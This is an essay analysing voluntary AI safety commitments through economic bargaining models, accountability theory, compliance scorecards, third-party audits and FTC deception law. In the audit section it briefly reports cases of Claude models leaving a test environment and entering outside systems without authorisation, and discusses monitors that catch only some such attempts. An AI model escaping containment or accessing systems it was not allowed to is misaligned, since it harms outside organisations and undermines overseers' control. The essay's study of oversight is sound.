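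In an invented example, voluntary effort s costs a company s², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. A law would require effort 10 at a cost of 125. The same effort would cost only 100 if the company chose its own methods, and the law's paperwork and rigidity add the other 25. If the law has a 0.4 chance of passing, its expected cost to the company is 0.4 × 125 = 50, so the company will accept any deal that requires effort of up to √50, or about 7.1. Without a deal, the government can expect effort of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Both sides therefore gain from any deal that sets effort between 4 and 7.1.

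If the chance of a law drops to 0.1, the company accepts at most 3.5, and the government can expect only 1 without a deal. The two sides can still agree, but the best deal the government can get is now worse than the worst one it would have accepted before.

| Probability of a law | Most effort the company accepts | Expected effort without a deal | Share of the maximum promise the company must keep for the government to break even |
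|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 1 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 4 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The company would accept 7.1 to avoid an expected 4 mainly because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A certain 4 costs the company 16, while a 40% chance of having to do 10 costs far more on average. Even if the law were no more expensive than voluntary action, the company would go up to about 6.3. It would go from there to 7.1 because voluntary action is more flexible than the law. This matters for AI because some safety measures may not have rising costs. If every unit of effort cost 10 and the law had no extra costs, the company would accept at most 4, and there would be no gain to share.

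Where the deal falls between 4 and 7.1 depends on who bargains better. The lower limit can also fall. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) include the political difficulty of passing a law, which the government avoids by settling. If avoiding it is worth one unit of effort to the government, it will settle for 3 instead of 4. So when a law is politically hard to pass, promises replace it and are also weaker.

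Negotiating with several companies is harder. In a companion paper, *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely. If promises from five companies are enough to hold off a law, a sixth benefits without promising anything. If all of them must agree, the company most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome, which Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, calls the "toughest firm principle". This could be one reason the White House accord, which needed six signatures, contains so little that the companies weren't already doing.

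### If the company breaks the deal

So far the example has assumed that the company does whatever it promises. Suppose instead that it promises 7.1 and delivers half. The government gets about 3.5, less than the 4 it could have expected by refusing the deal and seeking legislation.

The last column of the table shows how much of its promise the company must keep for the deal to be worthwhile. A government with almost no chance of passing a law can accept a badly kept promise because its alternative is so poor, but one that is close to passing a law can't. These figures also make the deal look too good, because they are calculated as if the government had bargained the company up to its maximum. If it had settled for 5 when the chance of a law was 0.4, the company would have to keep 80% of its promise.

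*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) studies a company that is free to cheat. The government can punish cheating only by going back to the legislature, which takes time, so the company gives the punishment less weight. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the company puts on a future cost compared with a present one. Glachant's condition, adapted to the example, is that the company keeps its promise only if s² ≤ δ × 50. If δ is 0.5, it will keep a promise of up to 5.

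A company will sign a promise of any size, because signing is free and at least postpones the law, even if the company never meant to comply. A government that pushes for a promise of size 7 instead of 5 may therefore get nothing.

In Glachant's model, the company can also lobby the legislature. Lobbying weakens the law, which makes a voluntary deal look better by comparison but also weakens the punishment for breaking it. In Glachant's somewhat preliminary results, voluntary deals do better than legislation when lawmakers resist lobbying and the company is patient, and also when lawmakers are easily lobbied and the company is impatient. The second case seems to resemble Washington in 2026, with a well-funded industry and companies in a hurry. But voluntary deals do better in that case largely because the law would be so weak.

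### Acting before anyone asks

Companies sometimes make promises without a government across the table. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain this as a way to stop a campaign for stricter law before it starts. Their model has three stages:

1. Companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see this and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. Organising has a fixed cost. If they go ahead, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory level.
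3. Companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

The companies' aim in the first stage is to do just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, give a simple formula for this amount in a similar model. If a campaign costs an advocacy group k, measured in units of effort, the company must volunteer

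V = L − k/p

In the example, with L = 10 and p = 0.4, suppose k = 2. The company volunteers 5, at a cost of 25, and avoids an expected cost of 50. The group could campaign for a 40% chance of 10, but it would be no better off after paying for the campaign, so it doesn't try. Pre-emption helps the public, which gets a certain 5 instead of an expected 4.

If k is 3, the company needs to volunteer only 2.5. The group still prefers this to a campaign, which would leave it with 4 − 3 = 1 if the company had done nothing. But the public gets 2.5, whereas a campaign would have produced 4 on average. If k reaches 4, the group would never campaign, so the company offers nothing.

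Maxwell and colleagues are more optimistic, showing that under certain conditions pre-emption makes both companies and consumers better off once lobbying costs are counted. They reason that early action puts consumers in a better starting position for a campaign, so if consumers still choose not to campaign, they must be content with what they have. This argument is good when the people who would pay for the campaign are also the people at risk, but in AI they mostly aren't. A few advocacy groups pay for campaigns, while everybody bears the risk, and people with no connection to those groups gain nothing when the groups save money by not campaigning.

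Maxwell and colleagues also assume that early action is binding, for instance because a factory has installed cleaner equipment. An AI company's policy document is much easier to undo. If the company drops its policy after the campaigning has stopped, the public loses what the policy provided and has to organise again.

Early action can also weaken a later negotiated deal. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the government chooses how hard to push for a law, and it pushes less when the company has already done something, because a law would then add less. If the company in the example does 2 units early and this cuts the chance of a law from 0.4 to 0.32, the most it would then accept in a negotiated deal falls from 7.1 to about 6.5. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early action lowers welfare when a voluntary agreement follows, but raises it when the government's only other option is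 a law. An administration that prefers deals should therefore be a bit wary of companies that already have their own safety policies.

Most economists and officials expect a stronger threat to produce more voluntary action. Lyon and Maxwell show that this isn't always true. Let campaigning be cheap in the example, with k at 0.5:

- If a law has a 6% chance of passing, the company volunteers 1.7, because it is cheap to keep the group at home.
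- At 40%, the company would have to volunteer 8.75, at a cost of about 77. This is more than the 50 it expects to lose from a campaign, so it volunteers nothing and takes the risk.
- At 90%, a law is nearly certain, and the company volunteers 9.4 to avoid the extra costs of legal compliance.

Unlike in Segerson and Miceli's model, nobody has agreed to drop the law, so an offer is only worth making if it fully satisfies the company's opponents.

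### A race between AI developers

These models are about polluters, who don't usually compete to finish first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI developers in a race. The commitments it studies come with punishments, unlike those in the White House approach, which the title seems to endorse.

Developers race in pairs. In each round, a developer can be safe, which costs c and limits its speed to 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and lets it work at a higher speed v (Han and colleagues call this s). The two share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. A race takes W rounds at safe speed, and the winner gets a prize B, which the two split if they tie. An unsafe developer has a probability r of a disaster in which it loses everything. In the main runs b is 4, c is 1, W is 100 and B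 is 10,000, so the prize matters far more than what developers earn during the race.

Before racing, two developers can commit to being safe, but the commitment takes effect only if both make it. Han and colleagues compare five strategies, which have plainer names here than in the paper.

| Strategy | Commits? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, otherwise unsafe; punishes a rival who breaks the commitment |
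| Signatory | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Cautious outsider | No | Always safe |

Punishment slows the cheat and also slows the enforcer somewhat. In another version, an outside institution punishes cheats and there are no enforcers.

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers in which strategies spread by imitation. A developer compares its payoff with another's and may copy that developer's strategy. The chance of copying is 50% when their payoffs are equal, and it rises with the other developer's advantage in payoff. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate how much of the time the population spends in each strategy.

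What happens depends on r and v. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn more between them as long as (1 − r) × v is greater than 1. This means that r must be below 1 − 1/v, or 33% when v is 1.5. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one to the whole prize, so without punishment unsafe conduct spreads until r reaches 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. There are three regions:

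- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and pays better for the developers as a group.
- Between 33% and 78%, it spreads although they would all do better by being safe.
- Above 78%, safety spreads without any help.

Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitments with a compulsory rule that punishes all unsafe conduct, whatever the risk. Commitments do better in the low-risk region, where a compulsory rule suppresses fast development that the model counts as beneficial if punishment is strong and puts little burden on the punisher. Under voluntary commitments, developers who openly take risks can carry on. Commitments also do better in the lower part of the middle region, where they lead to less unsafe conduct than the compulsory rule, especially when punishing puts a heavy burden on the punisher. Enforcers become dominant there, partly because they act unsafely towards anyone who won't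 commit, so refusing to commit brings no advantage. A variant in which enforcers stay safe regardless gave similar results. At higher risks, both systems produce mostly safe conduct.

There are several reasons not to read this as a case for the promises AI companies have made, the most important being that the punishments are severe. In the main runs, punishment cuts a cheating company's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe rival. No signatory of the White House accord faces anything like this. Han and colleagues say that enforcement is essential and that their scheme is closer to law than to ordinary soft law. In the terms used here, it is closest to co-regulation, except that companies can opt out.

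The model also assumes that rivals detect every breach, so a developer that breaks its commitment can be punished in the next round. In reality, a company can skip a safety test without anyone outside noticing. If rivals caught only half of all breaches, the average slowdown would halve. When Han and colleagues halved the punishment in the institutional version, results in the middle region got worse. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a more recent paper in the same tradition, drops the assumption of automatic detection. Its users choose how often to monitor AI systems, so an unsafe developer can benefit from users who have stopped checking.

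The model's measure of social benefit is strange because it assumes that a disaster destroys the unsafe developer's winnings but harms nobody else. Unsafe development with a 30% chance of disaster can therefore count as good for society. If a disaster also did the public harm worth nine times the prize, unsafe development would stop being beneficial at about a 3% chance of disaster instead of 33%, and most of what the model calls "over-regulation" would no longer count as such. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) partly defends the assumption by suggesting that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on developers and their immediate users. That may be so, but in the incidents before the White House accord, AI models broke into other people's computers.

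The compulsory rule is also easy to outperform because it applies regardless of risk, whereas a legislature could exempt low-risk development. Han and colleagues reply that regulators often can't measure a new technology's risk until it is in wide use. This is a fair point, but it also applies to the developers who decide whether to commit.

### Real AI companies and the chance of a law

The simplest prediction is that a weak threat of regulation produces weak promises, and the American record fits it reasonably well. No federal bill was close to passing in July 2023 or September 2026, and the promises companies made at those times required little of them. The fit is loose, because nobody knows how likely the executives thought regulation was, and there is no scale for comparing the strength of promises such as an external audit and a shutdown procedure.

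Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, offers another explanation for the same facts, arguing that voluntary programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has blocked stronger ones. On this view, a voluntary agreement may indicate that the threat of regulation has failed, whereas in Segerson and Miceli's model the threat makes companies sign. Readers can't tell from the text of a commitment which explanation is correct.

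AI companies can also change the probability that a law passes, which Segerson and Miceli hold fixed. In the example, cutting that probability from 0.4 to 0.1 would reduce the law's expected cost from 50 to 12.5, so the company should be willing to spend up to 37.5 on lobbying. If lobbying is cheaper than safety, the company will lobby first and make a smaller promise afterwards. This incentive helps explain Leading the Future's $100 million.

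The government may also be unable to guarantee what it offers in return. The bargaining model assumes that a deal rules out a law, but a US president can't promise that Congress or California won't legislate. When the Biden White House announced the companies' promises, it also said it would seek legislation. If a deal only halves the chance of a law, from 0.4 to 0.2, the most the company in the example will accept falls from 7.1 to about 5.6. To get better promises, a government would need to make a law likely if companies refuse and unlikely if they deliver, and the American system makes both difficult.

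A disaster could suddenly make regulation more likely. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists the effect of scandals and highly publicised failures on developers' incentives among the questions for future research. If companies expect a failure to bring a much harsher law, they have a reason to take precautions even when Congress isn't acting. But each company would bear only part of that law's burden, and a careful company would be subject to it even if a careless rival had caused the disaster.

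## Accountability and who can check a promise

AI developers privately test models, secure their weights and debate release dates. A promise about this work means little unless someone outside the company can see what it did and act on that information.

### Actors and forums

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a restaurant owner is accountable to a food inspector because the owner has to open the kitchen, the inspector can ask how old the chicken is, and the council can close the restaurant.

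The definition can cover voluntary commitments, because Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as in voluntary audits. Consequences can be informal too, such as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An audit office usually can't force an agency to stop wasting money, but it can expose the waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not punish anyone.

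Bovens argues that transparency alone does not amount to accountability. A company can publish a document without giving anyone the right to ask follow-up questions.

| Element | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to explain | Public reports on new models; very little for the other commitments | Internal teams and auditors report to a committee of the board |
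| Forum | None named | The auditor and the committee, both appointed by the company; a government task force follows up |
| Questions | Anyone may ask, but no one can insist on an answer | The committee can question managers; the auditor's rights depend on its contract |
| Judgement | Nobody has the job | The auditor assesses whether controls work as intended |
| Consequences | Bad publicity | The committee can have faults fixed; bad publicity if the findings get out |

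When the commitments were announced in 2023, O'Brien and Miller, two reporters who covered them, pointed out that they didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A year later, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review tried to fill that gap by asking the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise. Six replied. Inflection AI did not, and it faced no consequences. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff by then, so the silence is understandable, but a body with the power to compel a reply would have got one from someone.

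The accord does better, though mostly inside the company. If a manager hides a failed safety control, the auditor may find it and the board committee can make the manager fix it. This resembles Bovens's example of the audit office and parliament. But the committee is part of the company, so managers answer to directors while the company still answers to no one else. The arrangement is weakest when the decision belongs to the person at the top. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, controls most of the votes at Meta, so the directors who would judge Meta's controls owe their seats largely to him.

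The government's task force is the best candidate for an outside forum, since it can at least call the companies to a meeting and ask them questions. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). That board would count as a forum only if it could demand documents and answers.

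### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The most thorough check on the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. The three indicators for red-teaming, for instance, are whether the company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the testing covers every risk the text lists. Applying all 30 indicators to the 16 signatories took 480 judgements.

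A company earned a point only for evidence it had published itself by 31 December 2024, not for leaks or press reports. Two members of the team scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and agreed on 75.6% of the items. The whole team then settled the other 117 items. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Companies earned about half of the available points, so two people marking at random in the same proportions would agree about half the time, and 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement.

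The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
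| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because their main models produce no audio or images |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do; five published safety evaluations covering severe risks |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered trust and safety teams |
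| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the promises, and their figures support this. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Signing early therefore seems to have mattered less than being a large developer that had safety staff and published regularly.

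The watermarking result also inflates some totals. Inflection earned 11 points, four of them for watermarking audio and images that its main models don't make.

The most worrying result concerns the security of model weights, since a thief who obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed two of the three practices, Amazon and Google each showed one, and the rest showed none, for an average of 17%. The results also include a figure of 22.9%, which depends on giving Palantir full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models. The accompanying text, however, lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero.

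Companies have a reasonable excuse for not describing their defences in detail, because the details would help attackers. But a company can disclose that it has a programme for detecting disloyal staff without revealing how the programme works. For each of the three practices, at least one company said publicly that it followed it.

### What counts as an empowered team

In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The phrase has no baseline and doesn't specify what power the team should have or over whom. Wang and colleagues had to write their own test to score the commitment. Under that test, the company must explicitly identify such a team, and its documents must indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

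Google passed because its trust and safety team carries out reviews before products launch. Inflection passed because its safety team could block malicious users and add safeguards. Microsoft had a responsible AI council and Cohere had a Responsibility Council, but neither earned the point.

OpenAI also failed, because Wang and colleagues found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. It did have a Safety and Security Committee, and it had announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety. That is arguably more power than Inflection's team had. If "trust and safety teams" covers any body with authority over safety, OpenAI would get the point, and perhaps Microsoft and Cohere would too. A stricter reading might require a budget and a record of the team overruling somebody, and possibly no company would meet that standard.

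None of these readings is clearly wrong. The score of two companies out of sixteen therefore depends partly on the companies and partly on how Wang and colleagues chose to interpret incomplete wording. The indicator on protecting children has a similar problem. Meta earned that point for working with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps regardless of contrary ones, and ended up doubting whether commitments this general mean much.

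### Disclosure, conduct and cause

A low score doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish much, so a company could have excellent security and still score zero on security. For example, OpenAI got no point for detecting insider threats, although the sources for that entry include a 2024 news story about OpenAI hiring someone to investigate its own employees. A high score doesn't show that a company kept its promise either, because the company can describe a procedure on its website and skip it when a launch is running late.

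Public reporting is the exception, because publishing is what the company promised to do. Only five of the sixteen companies published safety evaluations covering severe risks, but it is hard to say that the other eleven broke their promise. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, which for Microsoft was Phi-4, a small model far below the industry frontier. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than that frontier. The version for the September signatories used the company's own most advanced model as the threshold, so companies on the same list had made promises of different scope.

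The study also can't show that the promises caused anything. It has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. Its search prompt covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first signatures. OpenAI earned points for a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who find flaws) launched in April 2023. All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, but as Wang and colleagues say, they have strong market incentives to do that. A better test would score signatories and similar non-signatories before and after the promise and compare the changes.

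The 53% is informative about accountability, even though it is not a compliance rate. A team of researchers read hundreds of documents about some of the most closely watched companies in the world, and for roughly half of the companies' promises, they could not find public evidence that the companies had kept them.

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from this:

- Commitments should be precise, stating a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
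- They should be targeted at particular companies or at a particular role in the industry, so that a company that trains no models isn't promising to guard their weights.
- They should allow public verification, for instance through a report six months later on what the company did about each promise.

The 2026 accord follows these recommendations only in part. Its four layers are more concrete than "empowering" a team, and the later dates help. But Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as OpenAI, and the accord includes no public report on compliance. Companies could publish such reports without waiting for a government. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for other companies, but note that it doesn't prove compliance.

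### Late reports and the Seoul commitments

The central promise made at Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and METR listed nothing from Mistral AI or Zhipu AI. The count depends on what qualifies as a framework, since xAI's was still a draft. xAI said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that deadline in May 2025, and published the final version in August.

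Developers have been less reliable in keeping promises about individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google said the first release was experimental, though the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its safety report in August.

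It is debatable whether any of these broke a promise. Neither the Seoul text nor the 2023 text sets a deadline for reporting on a model, and OpenAI's explanation is quite plausible under the 2023 definition of which models count. The problem is that the company decides whether a release is experimental or a model is at the frontier, and does so when it has a product to launch.

Government testers have also had to wait for access to models. At the first AI summit, in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading companies would let governments test models before release. Politico reported the following April that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their next models. Google told Time that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. Testing after release can still find problems, but the government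 can no longer ask the company to fix them before the public gets the model.

Time reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. The parliamentarians acted as a forum of sorts, questioning Google and judging its conduct, but the only consequence was some bad press.

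### Scorecards since 2025

Other groups have since graded the companies, mostly on broader questions than whether they kept a particular promise. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-minus.

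*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks that companies had written after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, so a few weak companies don't fully explain the low scores.

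OpenAI scored 83% with Wang and colleagues, a C+ with the Future of Life Institute's panel and below 35% with Stelling and colleagues. These scores don't contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues gave a point for evidence that a practice existed, while Stelling and colleagues asked how well a framework would manage risk. A company that fully keeps a weak promise can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. The scorecards agree more on the order of the companies, with Anthropic and OpenAI usually near the top, than on how good the best company is.

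The average score in Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the fall is due to tougher criteria and a different set of companies, but it is still hard to argue that voluntary disclosure has been steadily improving.

Journalists and customers can quote a scorecard, and companies sometimes publish more to raise their grade. But graders have no right to see internal information, so they mostly measure what companies choose to disclose. An external auditor could in principle do better.

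### Auditors hired by the companies

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and nothing in the published terms suggests that anyone else will pay. This is normal in business, but it creates a conflict of interest because an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment with factories that the state required to have audits. Ordinarily, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors chosen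 by the factories tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. AI audits also differ because no instrument measures the quality of a safety control. That probably makes the conflict worse, since auditors who rely more on judgement can more easily be lenient. The task force could copy the main features by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning them and collecting the fees. Companies could fairly object that they would lose some control over who sees their secrets, but confidentiality rules and a right to object to a particular auditor would address much of that concern.

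Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it relies on them for early access to models. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get the next model in time, or at all.

How much the auditor sees matters as much as who pays. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access:

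- With black-box access, the auditor can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs.
- White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, including its weights.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material, such as training data, code, documents and the results of the company's own tests.

The recent security incidents show why the last of these matters. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. To judge whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch another case, an auditor would need the logs from those tests, the alerts that staff received and probably access to the staff themselves. The auditor would learn almost nothing about the monitoring by talking to the finished model. The accord's published terms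 don't specify any level of access, so the contract between the company and the auditor will determine it.

Auditors also need enough time, because they may learn less from three days of full access than from three months of partial access. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test some of its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones.

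*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make such differences visible. The lowest involves a time-limited audit, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the six signatories stated which level they had bought, outsiders could at least tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

An auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, says accountability includes setting and applying standards for judging conduct. Financial auditors use accounting rules that their clients didn't write, but the accord's auditors can compare a company only with its own intentions. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of a model's attempts to enter outside systems, and it does. The auditor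 can truthfully report that the control works as intended, even though the other 40% of attempts succeed.

The minimum standards due in January won't solve this by themselves, because each company sets its own. The six companies' regular meetings might produce a common standard, which would let auditors compare the companies, but the companies under audit would still be writing it. An outside body could set the standard instead, or auditors could be required to report whether the controls are adequate as well as whether they work.

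The last gap is that the accord doesn't require anyone to pass the auditors' findings on to the government or the public. The December commitments that Stan lists also don't include naming the auditor or publishing its findings. A company could receive a damning report in 2027, and outsiders might never learn of it.

Even when evaluators publish their findings, the company may influence the text. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR notes that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the report because METR had seen sensitive information. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and some review is reasonable, since a report might contain security details or instructions for misuse. But a right to remove such material is much narrower than a right to approve the whole report. An audit contract could grant only the narrower right and require the auditor to state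 how much the company removed. The public version could still name the auditor and describe what it saw, the standard it used and which serious faults the company had not yet fixed.

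## Enforcement when a voluntary promise is broken

If an auditor, a leak or an accident reveals that a company has ignored a safety promise, nobody can sue it simply for breaching the White House accord. But the promise is also a public statement by a business, so general laws on misleading statements can apply if the company tells customers or investors one thing and does another. These laws don't require a company to promise anything.

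| Route | Who may act | What they must prove | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deception law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices | An order to stop; large fines usually come only if the company breaks the order |
| State consumer law (California's version) | The attorney general and some other public lawyers; private parties who lost money or property | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Court orders and repayment; public lawyers can also seek penalties |
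| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors; in most private suits also intent or recklessness, reliance and a resulting loss | Damages, penalties, surrender of profits |
| Contract | The other party, and occasionally an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit | An agreement, a breach and usually a loss | Damages, sometimes an order to perform |

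### The FTC's test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, which it later condensed into one sentence (FTC 2016).

The FTC must first identify a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. It doesn't need to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. Broken promises can qualify, and the FTC gives the example of a business that fails to perform services it promised by contract. An AI company might argue that it planned to test its models when it made the promise and later changed its mind. That defence gets weaker the longer the promise stays on the company's website, because readers will take it as a description of the company's current practice.

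The agency then asks how a reasonable consumer would understand the statement. If a company directs a claim at a particular group, the FTC takes that group's perspective, so it could read a safety document written for hospitals differently from an advertisement for students. Small print may not help much, because the agency looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a commentary on the 2023 promises.

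Finally, the misleading point must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do about a product. This is probably the hardest element to prove for promises about catastrophic risk. Someone who wants help with a tax form may not care whether the developer tested its chatbot for biological risk, since the danger is mostly to other people. The FTC has a reasonable answer, because it presumes that express claims are material. It presumes the same of claims involving health or safety, but it is unclear how far that second presumption extends to harm that would mostly fall on people who never used the product.

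Only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act, and its remedies for a first offence are mild. The agency usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that bans further misrepresentation and may require outside assessments. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering consumers' money. Facebook paid no fine in 2012 when it settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the resulting order.

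Deception law also lets a company comply by changing its public statements instead of its conduct. A developer that announces it will stop testing for biological risk has not misled anyone who buys its products afterwards.

### Two promises compared

Suppose a company says, "We will test every model for biological risk before release," but then launches a model and runs the tests two weeks later. The FTC can demand the test records and compare their dates with the release date. One exception makes the statement false because the company wrote "every". The claim is also express and concerns safety, which makes it easier to show that the claim was material.

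The company could still argue about what its promise meant. It might say that a small update isn't a new model, that a public preview isn't a release, or that asking the model ten questions about viruses the night before launch was a test. The FTC looks at the overall impression a promise gives, and a reasonable reader would expect a more serious test than that. These are ordinary disputes that a court could settle with evidence.

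Suppose a company says, "We will empower our safety teams." It then cuts its main safety team by half, and the chief executive overrules the remaining staff on a launch date. The company replies that the team has better tools than before and that an empowered team can still lose an argument. No record could show whether the company broke its promise, because the promise gives no baseline for comparison. The FTC would have to show, perhaps with a survey, that reasonable consumers understood the sentence to mean something definite and that this meaning affected their choices. The FTC would have a good case only in an extreme situation, such as if the company had already disbanded the team when it published the promise.

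A voluntary promise is easier to enforce if it includes a number, though still not easy. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, after the team had broken up, that the team never received that share. Computing power can be measured, so this promise was much firmer than one about "empowering" anyone. But OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years, so it could say it still had time.

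Enforcing precise promises therefore has an awkward side effect. A company's lawyers can reduce its legal risk by making the next promise vaguer.

### Whether the FTC polices the 2023 commitments

Some commentators argued in July 2023 that the White House commitments were less voluntary than they looked. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), observed that the text had no enforcement terms but that a company ignoring it could face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Kelley Drye went further, predicting that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the pledges. It considered some of them already specific enough to enforce, including the promises to test for listed risks and to report what models can and can't do.

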